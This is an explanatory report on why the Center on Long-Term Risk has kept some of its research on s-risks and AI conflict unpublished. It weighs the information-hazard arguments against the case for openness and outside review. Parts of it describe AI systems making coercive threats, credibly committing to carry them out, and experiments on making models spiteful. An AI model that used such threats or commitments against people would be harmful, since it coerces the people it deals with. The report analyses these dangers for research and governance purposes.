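# Publication restraint in research on s-risks and AI conflict at the Center on Long-Term Risk

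## What CLR studies and how much of its work has stayed internal

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, and what might prevent it. Its researchers work on conflict and bargaining between AI systems, malicious traits in language models, and strategy. They have published much of this work and kept some of it internal. Research on threats could in principle help someone make them, which is a reason to keep it private. People disagree about whether that reason is good enough, and the answer depends largely on what CLR has held back and why.

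CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all the work that year at no cost, and the organization spent $28,422 in 2014. For its first eight years it was a project of Swiss charities, chiefly the Effective Altruism Foundation. It moved its headquarters from Berlin to London in late 2019, took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, and became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. Its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering. The staff write on CLR's *About us* page that they believe large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering.

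### S-risks, threats and information hazards

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which dates the term to 2016, defined it more technically in its review of 2022 as a risk of suffering that is significant relative to all the suffering one should expect in the future.

CLR sorts s-risks by whether they come from malevolence, accident or conflict, and it has put most of its effort into conflict because of strategic threats. A strategic threat is a promise to harm what a target values unless the target complies. Suppose an AI system wants resources from a party that cares above all about preventing suffering. The obvious threat is to cause a lot of suffering. If the target refuses and the threatener has bound itself to follow through, the suffering happens even though neither side wanted it for its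 own sake.

In *Our plans for 2020* (2019), CLR staff wrote that threats of this kind, by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI help, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". "Expected" means weighted by probability, so an unlikely event can rank high if it would be bad enough. They reasoned that threats have endangered civilisation before, most obviously in the Cold War, and that the possible damage may grow a great deal once AI systems can transform society. This was a judgement about priorities, and they gave no numerical estimate.

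An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry credits the concept to a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A correct account of which threats work, and on whom, might help both those who make threats and those who face them. Publication restraint means deliberately not publishing such an account, or sharing it only in part or only with chosen readers. A draft that is unpublished only because nobody has finished it is not an example of restraint.

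### The record from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 CLR dropped its other projects to focus on research. That year its staff circulated nine internal articles and working papers among participants in its research workshops. It held three workshops, and the one in the San Francisco Bay Area drew 21 researchers from institutes and companies including DeepMind and OpenAI. CLR also invited readers of its annual review to get in touch if they wanted to comment on internal drafts, so its internal work was fairly open to outsiders from the start.

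In the same review's section on mistakes, the staff wrote that they were satisfied with their drafts but "fell short on our goals to produce written research output", whether for publication or at least for sharing with peers. CLR would probably not have listed a lack of output as a mistake if it had decided on principle to withhold those nine papers. It might still have wanted to withhold one or two of them, and the review doesn't give their titles.

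The next year looked similar. In CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the staff described their successes as mostly long-term capacity and internal research progress, "rather than public research dissemination". They hired six people for the research team. Their list of public research for 2020 has ten entries, including an early paper on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. They also did internal work on malevolence, including how a preference for creating suffering could arise in an AI system, and planned to publish parts of it in 2021.

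CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists twelve published research reports for 2021. Judging by their titles, only about four concern conflict, bargaining or coordination around AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote half of the twelve, and most of those are about forecasting AI progress. The number of publications is therefore a poor measure of how open CLR was about threats in particular. That same year, staff were building game-theoretic models of conflict as internal tools, which they expected would help them explain conflict dynamics to outsiders, including people at AI companies.

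In its review of 2022, CLR wrote that a "significant majority" of the research by its Causes of Conflict group had not reached its target audiences. The group had published a sequence of posts on when technical work can reduce conflict between advanced AI systems, and it had sent internal documents to individual outside researchers, but most of its research stayed internal.

In his report on 2023, Jesse Clifton, by then CLR's executive director, said that a main line of work that year concerned commitment races, in which each party has reason to lock in its demands before the others do and may cause disaster by doing so. The work also covered the conditions under which SPIs could prevent catastrophic conflict. "Most of this work is non-public," he wrote, but he named two public documents that had come out of it and linked to the draft of a forthcoming paper on SPIs. The paper later appeared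 at AAMAS, an academic conference on multi-agent systems.

The closest thing to a review of 2024 is CLR's *2025 Plans*, a short statement of priorities with no account of unpublished work. It records CLR's plan to change direction and put most of its research effort into an "externally legible" agenda of experiments on language models, partly so that it could collaborate with AI companies and other safety researchers. Such work is easier to publish, and CLR has published plenty of it since.

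Some of CLR's 2025 research stayed internal. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions experiments, "not yet published", on training conditions that may make a model spiteful. It also describes a strand of work called strategic readiness, on when an intervention against s-risks is robust enough to carry out and when it might make matters worse. CLR published a memo summarising some earlier internal research on robustness, but much of the strand "remains non-public".

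CLR has also moved some work from restricted discussion to publication within a few months. During 2025, staff began drafting policies to propose to AI companies so that future systems would be more likely to use SPIs. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that a workshop discussed the proposals with outside attendees in February 2026, and that CLR published a research agenda incorporating their feedback in April. The update does not make clear whether the proposals themselves are public in full.

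CLR's *Research* page now lists 139 outputs dated from 2009, four years before the organisation began, to 2026. They range from forum posts to a paper in *Nature*, and researchers elsewhere led some of them. Apart from the nine papers of 2019, CLR has given no count of internal documents in these reviews, so nobody outside can work out what share of its research is public.

### Why the work stayed internal

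Research can go unpublished because publishing it would be dangerous, it is unfinished, nobody has time to write it up, or it was always meant for particular readers. Only the first reason concerns information hazards. CLR has given each of the other three at various times.

Research went unshared in 2022 mainly because it was unfinished. CLR wrote that much of the unshared work was still in progress and would go into summaries for outside stakeholders, with some of it intended for forums or academic venues. The same seems true of the 2025 spite experiments, since the phrase "not yet published" suggests that they were awaiting publication. An outsider might assume that safety concerns kept CLR from publishing a study of how to make a model spiteful. CLR gave no reason why only parts of its 2020 malevolence research would be published. The following year, it reported less progress in that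 area than planned because a key staff member had been ill for most of the year.

Illness is one of several signs that CLR was thinly staffed. It had about ten full-time equivalents at the end of 2020 and about fourteen a year later. By the end of 2022, Kokotajlo and his colleague Emery Cooper had accumulated "a large number of unpublished ideas to be written up", many of them about whether distant agents who reason alike should cooperate without communicating. Kokotajlo had left for OpenAI early that year, and a funding shortfall then made CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent. A year later Clifton wrote of "research debt", and his priority for the first half of 2024 was to turn internal progress into outputs that CLR could share. He did not say what had caused the debt, though three people had left during the year. In the summer of 2026 CLR named "very limited capacity" as the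 bottleneck on its SPI agenda. That remark was about progress in general, but the shortage of staff presumably limits how much research CLR can write up as well.

CLR has also produced material for a chosen audience. In its job advert *Work with us (2021)*, it told applicants for a modelling post that much of the work might be for internal use and so need not be polished. In 2022 CLR was developing content for an "overseer's manual", a guide for the people who supervise advanced AI systems, with advice on stopping those systems from locking in catastrophic approaches to bargaining. At the end of 2023 Clifton thought the team was ready to draft it, with plenty of outside input. In 2025 CLR reported that it had written "distillations" of earlier internal work on the manual for its collaborators in a neighbouring research community, including a post on how AI systems might need to be wiser.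 It did not say why it had written them for collaborators first, or what had become of the full manual. In a 2026 guide to testing models for reasoning that rules out SPIs, a researcher invited would-be collaborators into a private code repository without explaining why it was private.

CLR sometimes publishes research even when it was written for insiders. Tristan Cook's 2022 models of alien civilisations and of how fast to spend money on AI risk were primarily meant to inform CLR's own priorities, but he published both.

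In its annual reviews and updates from 2019 to 2026, CLR never says that it withheld a particular piece of research because sharing it would be hazardous. It gives no clear reason for two statements, Clifton's remark that most of the 2023 work on commitment races and SPIs was non-public and the similar remark about strategic readiness in 2025. Hazard is most likely to be the reason in these two cases, if it applies anywhere in this record, because both strands deal with how conflict goes wrong or how well-meant interventions backfire. But the post that describes the 2023 work also mentions the research debt and the plan to clear it, which suggests a competing explanation. CLR would not normally plan to turn research into shareable outputs if it thought sharing it was dangerous, though some of the material could have been an exception. On strategic readiness, CLR added only that the research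 had mainly supported its other two agendas. This may be meant as an explanation (the work was for in-house use) or merely as a description.

Not mentioning hazards is weak evidence, because an organisation that was withholding work because it seemed dangerous might well prefer not to say so in a fundraising post.

### Whether CLR has a written policy

CLR considers information hazards when it hires. In its 2021 advert, CLR asked candidates for permanent research posts and summer fellowships to have "a cautious approach to potential information hazards and other sensitive topics", but it did not list this among the criteria for the part-time modelling assistant. CLR used the same line in a 2022 hiring round and in its *Summer Research Fellowship 2023*, *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* and *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. In 2021 the permanent researchers also had to be good at communicating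 with academics and forum readers, so the job involved both caution and publication. CLR also treated information hazards as a research subject, and at the end of 2022 Cook was planning to model how they spread.

The hiring criterion shows that judgement about sensitive material matters, but it does not specify what counts as hazardous, who decides, or whether anyone reviews a decision to withhold. CLR does not appear to have published a policy that answers these questions. The annual reviews and job adverts do not contain one, and Clifton's reply to a reader under the 2023 review is about funding and careers. The *Transparency* page, which CLR last updated in October 2026, has budgets and plans but nothing on withholding research. It lists "conducting and publishing research" among the ways the charity pursues its purposes, which commits CLR to publishing in general but not to publishing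 everything. The 2019 communication guidelines cover how to write about s-risks, not whether to keep research secret.

Other organisations have written down such rules. For example, Conjecture, another AI safety group, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022 and thanked Kokotajlo, among others, for comments.

CLR may have an internal equivalent. At the end of 2021, it wrote that its policies seemed effective and covered "the most relevant areas", but admitted that it might always seem that way until a gap showed. It planned a systematic review of the policies for 2022. A year later, it reported that it had not done the review because it lacked operational capacity. It did not say in either year whether any of the policies dealt with publication.

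## The case for withholding research on threats

CLR has given a general reason for withholding research, though it may not have published a rule on doing so. In two footnotes to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, the staff wrote, "We consider raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful." They added that much of their research therefore remained unpublished, which made it hard to write a coherent public review of their progress. They had said the same a year earlier.

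This is CLR's clearest statement that it holds research back to avoid doing harm, but it is very short. The staff named no document and did not explain how salience does harm, and they were writing about s-risks in general, not threats in particular. They also did not say how much of the unpublished work they held back for this reason and how much was unfinished.

CLR's staff have also worried about backfire risk, the chance that work meant to reduce a harm makes it more likely or worse. In CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, they reported "more considered views" on "potential backfire risks from our work". After long discussions of how attempts to shape the far future could have large unintended effects, some had begun to study methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. Their best ideas for reducing s-risks were still either indirect, such as doing more research, or not robust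 enough to act on. They did not single out publication as a backfire risk, but if CLR was unsure that its best interventions would help, it had less reason to run even a small risk by publicising them.

CLR's annual reviews give no more detail than this. The more detailed arguments below come from other people, many of whom were writing about biological weapons and pandemics, and only some of those arguments apply well to threats.

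### How publication could do harm

A threatener needs to know what the target values, how much it would give up, and how to commit believably to following through. A theory of threats written for defenders could also help a threatener work these out. In *Types of information hazards*, Nick Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, a general idea that creates a risk when it spreads, even without detailed instructions.

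Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, compiled summaries of writing on information hazards that give reasons why someone capable of carrying out such a threat might not work out the theory alone. Many bad actors are not very sophisticated, and the key insight may be harder to reach than everything that comes after it. One example in the summaries is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but suddenly started happening when it was publicised. However, poisoning a capsule takes no special equipment, while causing suffering on an astronomical scale would take very advanced technology. The argument therefore seems stronger for humans with AI help than for a highly capable AI system acting by itself.

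Publishing a paper can also do harm when every claim in it is already public, because it can draw attention to those claims. Threatening something that the target doesn't care about is pointless, so a threatener has to find out who cares about what. A group that writes at length about how much it wants to prevent suffering, and how seriously it takes threats to cause it, may look worth threatening. A company that advertised its kidnap insurance would have a similar problem. This mechanism fits CLR's word "salience" fairly well, though CLR has not said that its staff had it in mind. The effect weakens once a topic gets a lot of attention anyway.

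Publication is also irreversible. CLR can release a private draft next year if it turns out to be harmless, so waiting is useful whenever the researchers expect to learn more about the danger. Nonlinear also noted a norm in computer security against publicising a vulnerability before there is a fix. For threats, this would mean not describing a weakness until a defence is ready, such as a workable surrogate goal (a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that threats are aimed at it). But waiting has a drawback too, because a defence is of little use if it reaches AI developers after their systems have locked in how they bargain.

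Finally, a public debate about whether some information is dangerous may be biased towards openness. People who think it is harmless can explain why in full, but those who think it is dangerous would often have to describe the danger to make their case, so they say something vague or stay quiet, as one forum commenter pointed out in reply to a call for more openness. The track record of secrecy is skewed too, because people hear about the secrets that leaked and not the ones that were kept. This bias is a good reason not to read much into a lopsided public debate, but it doesn't show that any particular paper is dangerous, and someone with a bad reason for secrecy could use the same argument. The cautious side still needs to make its case, at least to a few sceptics in private.

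### Weighing the hazard against the benefit

All four mechanisms are ways that publishing could do harm, but a paper on threats could also have benefits. In one of the posts that Nonlinear summarised, the value of a public statement about a catastrophic risk is the gain from better preparedness minus the added risk from what bad actors learn. Publishing research on threats could change both how often they occur and how much harm each one does.

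In an invented example, there is a 2% chance that someone will make a serious threat if a paper stays private. Such a threat does 100 units of harm on average, counting the cases in which the target gives in, so the expected harm is 2 units. Publishing the paper would raise the chance of a threat to 3%, but it would also help targets prepare, reducing the average harm to 60 units. The expected harm would then be 1.8 units, making publication slightly better. If the average harm fell only to about 67 units, the two options would be equal, and if it stayed above that, publishing would be worse.

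If publication doubles the chance of a threat, it has to more than halve the harm per threat to be worthwhile. The required reduction depends on the proportional increase in the chance of a threat, and so on how likely threats were to begin with. Suppose publication adds one percentage point. If the chance was already 40%, the harm per threat needs to fall by only about 2.4% to compensate, but if it was 0.1%, the harm has to fall by about 91%. People who think threats are likely anyway should therefore be more willing to publish than people who think they are unlikely. CLR's judgement that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering doesn't settle whether to publish, because it could be right whether threats are likely or unlikely.

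The example so far compares only publishing the paper with keeping it private, but CLR has often sent drafts to chosen readers instead. Suppose sharing the paper with a few dozen people who design AI systems would reduce the average harm to 70 units and leave the chance of a threat at 2%. The expected harm would be 1.4 units, lower than under either of the other options. This is probably the best argument for restraint, because it holds even if the research is useful, as long as most of the benefit comes from a small number of readers. It fails if the person who would have found the flaw in the paper, or a better defence, was not sent the draft.

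### The unilateralist's curse

Sharing a paper privately also increases the number of people who could publish it. This leads to the unilateralist's curse, in which harmful acts happen too often because any one of several people can act alone, so the most optimistic person decides. Suppose a paper is dangerous, ten people could each publish it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that someone publishes it. Even if each person had only a 1% chance of making the mistake, the chance that someone publishes it would be almost 10%.

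This result depends on the assumption that the ten people's errors are independent. People who have read the same drafts and talked to the same colleagues will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of a mistaken publication would be back at 10%. Pooling their judgements would also reduce the risk. If the ten agreed to publish only when at least six of them thought the paper safe, the chance of a mistaken publication would be roughly one in 7,000, again assuming independent errors.

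Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe and useful paper dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them would block it. The curse is a reason to consult other people before publishing and to take their disagreement seriously, but not to let the most worried person decide.

Corey Wood, who did the research for Nonlinear, suggested that the curse might even be a reason for openness, since somebody will release the idea anyway. Florian Dorner replied in the same notes that more openness would probably make people more likely to reveal hazardous information. A delay can also be worthwhile even if the information eventually gets out.

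### The 2019 communication guidelines

In 2019 CLR's staff worried about a different kind of unilateral action, that someone might read about s-risks and decide to bring about human extinction. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) advised writers whose main concern is to reduce suffering. (EAF is the Effective Altruism Foundation.) They thought a person was especially likely to do harm if they believed that the future will contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value by their own judgement, whatever others think, and that they should act on their explicit beliefs quite literally. The last of these was a core idea of effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible, so they did not want to discourage it in general. Instead, they chose to discourage acting unilaterally and to promote pessimism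 about the future less.

Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be, to present opposing views fairly, to promote compromise, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. If honesty and cooperation conflicted, writers should choose honesty. Most of this advice is about framing, but they also asked writers to reconsider publishing any text whose core message might lead readers to contemplate causing extinction, and suggested circulating such texts privately among researchers. They wrote that EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way.

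That restraint was a response to a hazard unrelated to threats. It also suggests that CLR's later footnotes about salience may refer to the danger that readers become pessimistic and do something violent. The footnotes are too brief to show whether the staff meant this, threats, or both.

The staff argued for the guidelines on the grounds that attempts to cause extinction would wrong other people, and would probably fail or backfire and so increase suffering. They also argued that a reputation for extremism would shut suffering-focused researchers out of work on AI alignment. In its plans for 2020, CLR wrote that it had a responsibility to ensure that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its writings would share its cooperative approach and its commitment against violence. It also expected the guidelines to increase interest from major funders, including Open Philanthropy, a large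 grantmaker.

CLR had worked on the guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy. Beckstead (2019) wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, for people focused on existential risks. He asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain terrible suffering, and to highlight assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the view that future lives will be good on average. Open Philanthropy, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bostrom and several others endorsed the document, which Beckstead did not intend for publication.

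Open Philanthropy recommended granting EAF $1 million over two years, with Beckstead as one of two grant investigators. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates the award to July 2019, the month Beckstead last updated his guidelines. Open Philanthropy wrote that such speculative, suffering-focused work needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". A major purpose of the grant was to encourage approaches that put more emphasis on goals shared by different value systems. The grant and the guidelines had similar aims, but this doesn't show that one was a condition of the other.

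Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked as a researcher at CLR under its earlier name, suspected that the grant had depended on the guidelines. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them, and he argued that the arrangement suppressed debate about ethics. His suspicion remains unconfirmed, because EAF declined to answer when he asked about it and Open Philanthropy told him that it had nothing to add to its grant page. He also wrote that he did not ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF.

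In a public discussion of CLR's plans, one reader made the milder complaint that the compromise was one-sided. The reader argued that people with more optimistic values already had reason to care about terrible futures, so they gave up little by mentioning them, while suffering-focused writers had to undermine their own views. CLR's side replied that both documents called for moral uncertainty and honest argument, that balanced writing would persuade more people, and that feedback from the community had been largely positive.

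The texts partly support the complaint. Beckstead did ask his readers to expose their own contested premises, which is more than the critic allowed. But Vollmer and colleagues recommended not mentioning that the future could be bad overall, and Beckstead made no equivalent request about saying it could be good overall. Stefan Torges, a co-author, acknowledged in a message quoted by Knutsson that they would promote pessimism about the future and s-risks "to a lesser extent". Torges thought this worthwhile because CLR's staff could now comment on more widely read work, including Toby Ord's then forthcoming book on existential risk.

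CLR admitted that it had not sought feedback on the guidelines systematically enough and should have published them in full sooner. It then made them public. It had planned to reassess them at the end of 2020 but postponed this to 2021, when it talked to Open Philanthropy and, according to CLR, extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It planned a more thorough reassessment for 2022 but did not report the result in its review of that year, although it did say that its care in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach. Clifton's report on 2023 does not mention the guidelines, so it is unclear whether the commitment is still in force.

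## The case for open publication and outside review

People object to secrecy about threats for two reasons. Some say outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden work is any good. Others say the danger is overstated, so there was little reason to hide the work. Someone can accept one objection and reject the other. A donor, for example, might agree that a paper on threats is dangerous and still want an independent review of it before giving money.

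### What an outsider could make of CLR

CLR's staff have conceded part of the first complaint. They wrote in 2022 that their unpublished research made it hard to review their progress in public.

A year earlier, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere had tried to work out what one would need to know to quantify the impact of groups concerned with the far future. He put CLR in an appendix for evaluations he was less sure about. He wrote that a fair evaluation would probably require a deep understanding of what CLR does, which he said he didn't have. He found its AI safety work "hard to judge as an outsider on the merits".

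He had some indirect evidence. CLR's research agenda on cooperation and conflict had drawn few comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He found the first post on malevolence very interesting, but doubted that proposals such as psychopathy tests for politicians were realistic. He valued Daniel Kokotajlo's work on when advanced AI might arrive, and had the impression that CLR was good at helping junior researchers. Overall, he was unsure how to think about CLR's impact.

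The budget was much easier to assess, and Sempere found CLR "particularly transparent" about it. CLR expected to spend $1.83 million in 2021 on the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff. Some commenters thought this was a lot compared with 80,000 Hours, which had about 19 staff and a budget of about $3 million. But CLR's budget per staff member was lower, at about $134,000 compared with $158,000.

The research Sempere struggled with was public, and he did not mention withheld papers. His difficulty suggests that CLR's work is hard for a non-specialist to assess, and publishing more of it might not have helped him much. He had similar trouble with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that publishes a great deal. In that case he was tempted to defer to Open Philanthropy, which had given $55 million to set it up and might have private knowledge.

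A former CLR summer research fellow replied to Sempere's questions one by one. The fellow had spent three months at CLR, did not share its focus on suffering, and was not a donor. The fellow thought all of CLR's research at the time was at least plausibly important and would probably matter to people with other values too, partly because work on AI conflict might also reduce the risk of extinction. The fellow disagreed with Sempere's suspicion that CLR was disconnected from similar groups, and listed half a dozen people who had worked both at CLR and elsewhere in the field.

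Anyone can check that list, but the fellow's opinion of the research is harder to check, so readers who accept it are relying on an insider's testimony. The fellow also admitted to not being an expert on the AI bargaining agenda. Another commenter pointed out that people with bad experiences of CLR might be reluctant to post about them, and the fellow agreed.

### Larks on secrecy

In *Larks's Shortform*, Larks announced that he would stop reviewing AI safety organisations after six years. The reviews took a lot of time, he had acquired many conflicts of interest, and large donors were funding the field much better than when he began. He had compared what each group produced in a year with what it spent, a method that works badly for a group that keeps its research private.

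Larks's review of 2019 shows the problem. He found that CLR's researchers, then still working under the old name, had not been lead authors of anything directly relevant to AI alignment that year, compared with four papers the year before. But CLR also circulated nine internal papers in 2019. Larks did not mention them or accuse CLR of secrecy. His main reservation was that the focus on suffering was ethically misguided, although he said that CLR seemed to approach it thoughtfully.

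Larks discussed secrecy at length when he reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group that had announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results internal by default. He had some sympathy with this policy, because he did not want researchers to publish too early for the sake of funding and thought people might avoid risky but necessary topics if they could not keep their results private. However, a group might also be secretive because it has nothing worth publishing, enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or is doing something wrong. Donors cannot easily tell these cases from justified caution. Larks also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to potential recruits.

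In December 2020 MIRI announced that the secret research programme it had launched in 2017 had been a disappointment and was being wound down. Larks had never given MIRI much credit for this work, so the news hardly changed his opinion. His scepticism was about right in this case, but outsiders know that only because MIRI reported the failure.

A donor who gave CLR no credit for unseen work would still have plenty to judge. In his review of 2021, Larks discussed five pieces of CLR's research, including the paper on safe Pareto improvements. The method seemed to him to require very competent people to instruct the AI agents, and he wondered why such people would need agents at all. One possible answer is that they delegate to save time. Larks could raise the question only because the paper was public.

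### CLR's plan for outside assessment

At the end of 2020, CLR's only systematic reviews of its work were in-house. In *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR's staff said they intended to ask outside experts to assess the quality and impact of their research, and were considering surveys, interviews and in-depth assessments of particular pieces of work. Sempere wrote that he was curious to see how that would go.

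It did not happen in 2021, which CLR blamed on a lack of capacity. CLR said it still lacked systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers". It called this "not ideal" and added that its idiosyncratic priorities made the problem hard to solve.

A year later CLR described a looser arrangement, in which it submitted papers to journals and conferences and asked relevant outside researchers to comment on drafts. It reported little of their feedback. Some had liked drafts of its posts on AI conflict, which got little engagement once published. Advice from alignment researchers had either supported what CLR was already doing or led it to shift its attention. The most specific praise was for Tristan Cook's model of alien civilisations, which an outside expert called "fascinating and complete", but the model was public and had little to do with threats. CLR does not appear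 to have published any outside assessment of its unpublished research.

CLR printed four testimonials in the same fundraising document. One came from a former summer fellow and another from a former employee, Kokotajlo, who wrote that the best thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation was happening at CLR. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was more reserved. He wrote that he had occasionally seen CLR make small amounts of progress and thought it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends", but was glad someone was doing the job because nobody else was trying. His testimonial is probably the most useful of the four to a donor, since people rarely put criticism in a testimonial unless they mean it. He did not say whether he had read any of the unpublished work.

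### What each kind of review can check

Suppose a group has written ten papers on threats and publishes the four it considers safe. Peer reviewers can check those four for errors, but they can't tell whether the other six are as good or whether the group was right to withhold them. The four may also be unrepresentative, for instance because abstract papers are more likely to seem safe. And reviewers don't usually ask whether the topic deserves a donor's money.

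Experts who read the work in private can judge all ten papers, including whether the six withheld ones are dangerous. But the group chooses the experts and decides how much of their opinion to pass on. CLR also has few people to choose from. Many of those who know the subject have worked there or share its assumptions, while a reader who rejects its priorities, as Larks did, might think a sound paper unimportant. CLR could partly address this by letting reviewers publish their names and an overall verdict, including how many of the withheld papers they would have withheld themselves. That need not reveal anything hazardous, though it would take scarce staff time.

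Donor evaluators can check budgets, staffing and governance, but they often don't examine the research in depth. Giving What We Can lists CLR among the programmes it supports, but says on its page *Center on Long-Term Risk* that it does not evaluate individual charities. It has no information about CLR's cost-effectiveness beyond its view that CLR works on an important problem and takes a reasonably promising approach. It bases that view on public information, so the listing is not evidence about unpublished work. Small donors also no longer have Larks's comparisons. A later overview of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, does not primarily aim to direct donations.

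Large funders are better placed, because they can ask to see private documents before they make a grant. CLR names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors, but it does not say what either of them read. CLR was in a good financial position at the end of 2021 primarily because of another funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which CLR's own staff were advising on grants. The people at that funder may have known CLR's research well, but they were hardly independent of CLR.

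### Whether the hazard is overstated

Kat Woods's *ASI Already Knows About Torture* (December 2025) argues for openness. It responds to people who worry that discussing s-risks from threats might give ideas to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system vastly more intelligent than people. Woods does not name CLR, whose stated worry about salience is broader and may be about human readers as much as AI systems. She could therefore be right without having answered CLR's worry.

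She first argues that ordinary threats take fewer resources and work better. A president told that an enormous number of simulated beings would be tortured unless he complied would think the speaker was crazy and ignore the threat. Even a philosopher who took the threat seriously would be easier to move by threatening their family, career or funding.

This is convincing for most people alive today, but less so for the cases that CLR studies, in which the target may be an AI system acting for people who care about suffering wherever it occurs. Such a system has no family or career to threaten. A rare kind of threat can also account for most of the harm. If one threat in 10,000 involved simulated suffering and was a million times as bad as each of the others, it would account for about 99% of the total.

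Woods also argues that a superintelligent system would think of these threats on its own. She compares worrying about giving it the idea to a snail worrying about giving humans the idea of slime. The system will have read the whole internet, and the basic idea is ancient. People have long threatened each other with eternal torment, and drug cartels threaten to torture their victims' relatives.

She is surely right about the basic idea, but her point about superintelligence does not cover human threateners or weaker AI systems. The cartels show that humans know about threats too, but not that they know everything a research group might find out, such as when a surrogate goal fails to protect the target. An AI system also can't learn unpublished findings from the internet, though a superintelligent one might well work them out.

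Her argument also weakens the case for publishing. If a superintelligent threatener needs no help from human researchers, a superintelligent target may not need their help with defences either. The research would then matter mostly before such systems exist, or while people are still deciding how to build them. Her argument is least reassuring during that time, because the threateners would be humans and weaker AI systems.

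Finally, Woods argues that a small, closed group is unlikely to solve a complex problem. She would not want to stake the future on the judgement of a few researchers even if they had made massive progress, which she thinks they have not. This is her best argument, because it doesn't depend on what a superintelligent system would know. Even a careful group may never notice a mistaken assumption that its members share.

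How far it counts against CLR depends on how closed the circle is. CLR has brought outsiders into its private discussions, and some public research has come out of them. CLR reports that Adrian Hutter of Google Zurich wrote a 2020 paper on learning in games between transparent opponents after conversations at one of its 2019 workshops. Publication, meanwhile, does not guarantee that many people will join in, as CLR found when its posts on AI conflict got little engagement. (A post that hardly anyone reads is also unlikely to inspire a threat.)

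Woods concludes that openness has the higher expected value, but she gives no numbers, and her third argument offers only a general reason to expect the benefits to outweigh any added risk.

A commenter replied that Woods's arguments had merit but were not new, and that there were plausible counterarguments. The commenter was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm, and would probably keep roughly the current level of caution, with a little more in some respects and a little less in others. The commenter's main objection was that a public post with an attention-grabbing title is hard to take back, so Woods should first have talked privately to people who were more worried, found out how widely opinions varied, and considered whether she was falling victim to the unilateralist's curse. If she hadn't, the commenter suggested taking the post down until she had.

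Woods answered that she had already spoken privately to "a bunch of people" and had heard nothing that changed her mind. She invited further counterarguments. She did not say who these people were, so readers cannot tell whether she had heard the strongest case for caution. The commenter did not state the counterarguments, perhaps for fear of spreading them.

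## What the published research agendas show about studying threats openly

CLR has published a good deal about threats despite its worries about salience. In the research agendas, its staff describe how threats between AI systems could work and how to defend against them. The agendas are therefore a fair test of whether researchers can publish defences without helping people who make threats.

### Threats in the 2020 agenda

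The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) released its main technical agenda around the turn of 2020. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) proposes research on preventing destructive conflict and coercion between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. It has sections on AI strategy and governance, credible commitments, peaceful bargaining, current machine-learning systems, human involvement in AI decisions, and the foundations of rational choice. CLR still describes the agenda as influential on its priorities.

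Clifton discussed threats openly, mostly through small mathematical games. In one, a threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The threatener would only lose by carrying out the threat after a refusal, so a target that expects the threatener to act rationally will refuse.

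He then described ways around this problem. A threatener can build a reputation by carrying out earlier threats, or convince the target that it has made itself unable to back down. It might also punish a refusal out of something like the spite that leads people to reject an unfair share of money, even though both sides then get nothing. All of this is useful to someone who wants to make a threat, but they could have learnt most of it from a textbook, because Clifton was drawing on a decades-old literature on commitment that includes Thomas Schelling's work of 1960.

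AI systems that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither side gains by submitting something else, because the other program would then defect. The same transparency could let a threatener prove that it will follow through, so both threateners and defenders would want to understand how this transparency works.

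In a short section on the downsides of the research, Clifton wrote that insights about credible commitment might "increase rather than decrease the efficacy and likelihood of compellent threats", meaning threats that force a target to do something. He also warned that crude use of idealised models might do more harm than good, as some people think it did in Cold War strategy. He called for research on these dangers but did not suggest any rule there about what to publish.

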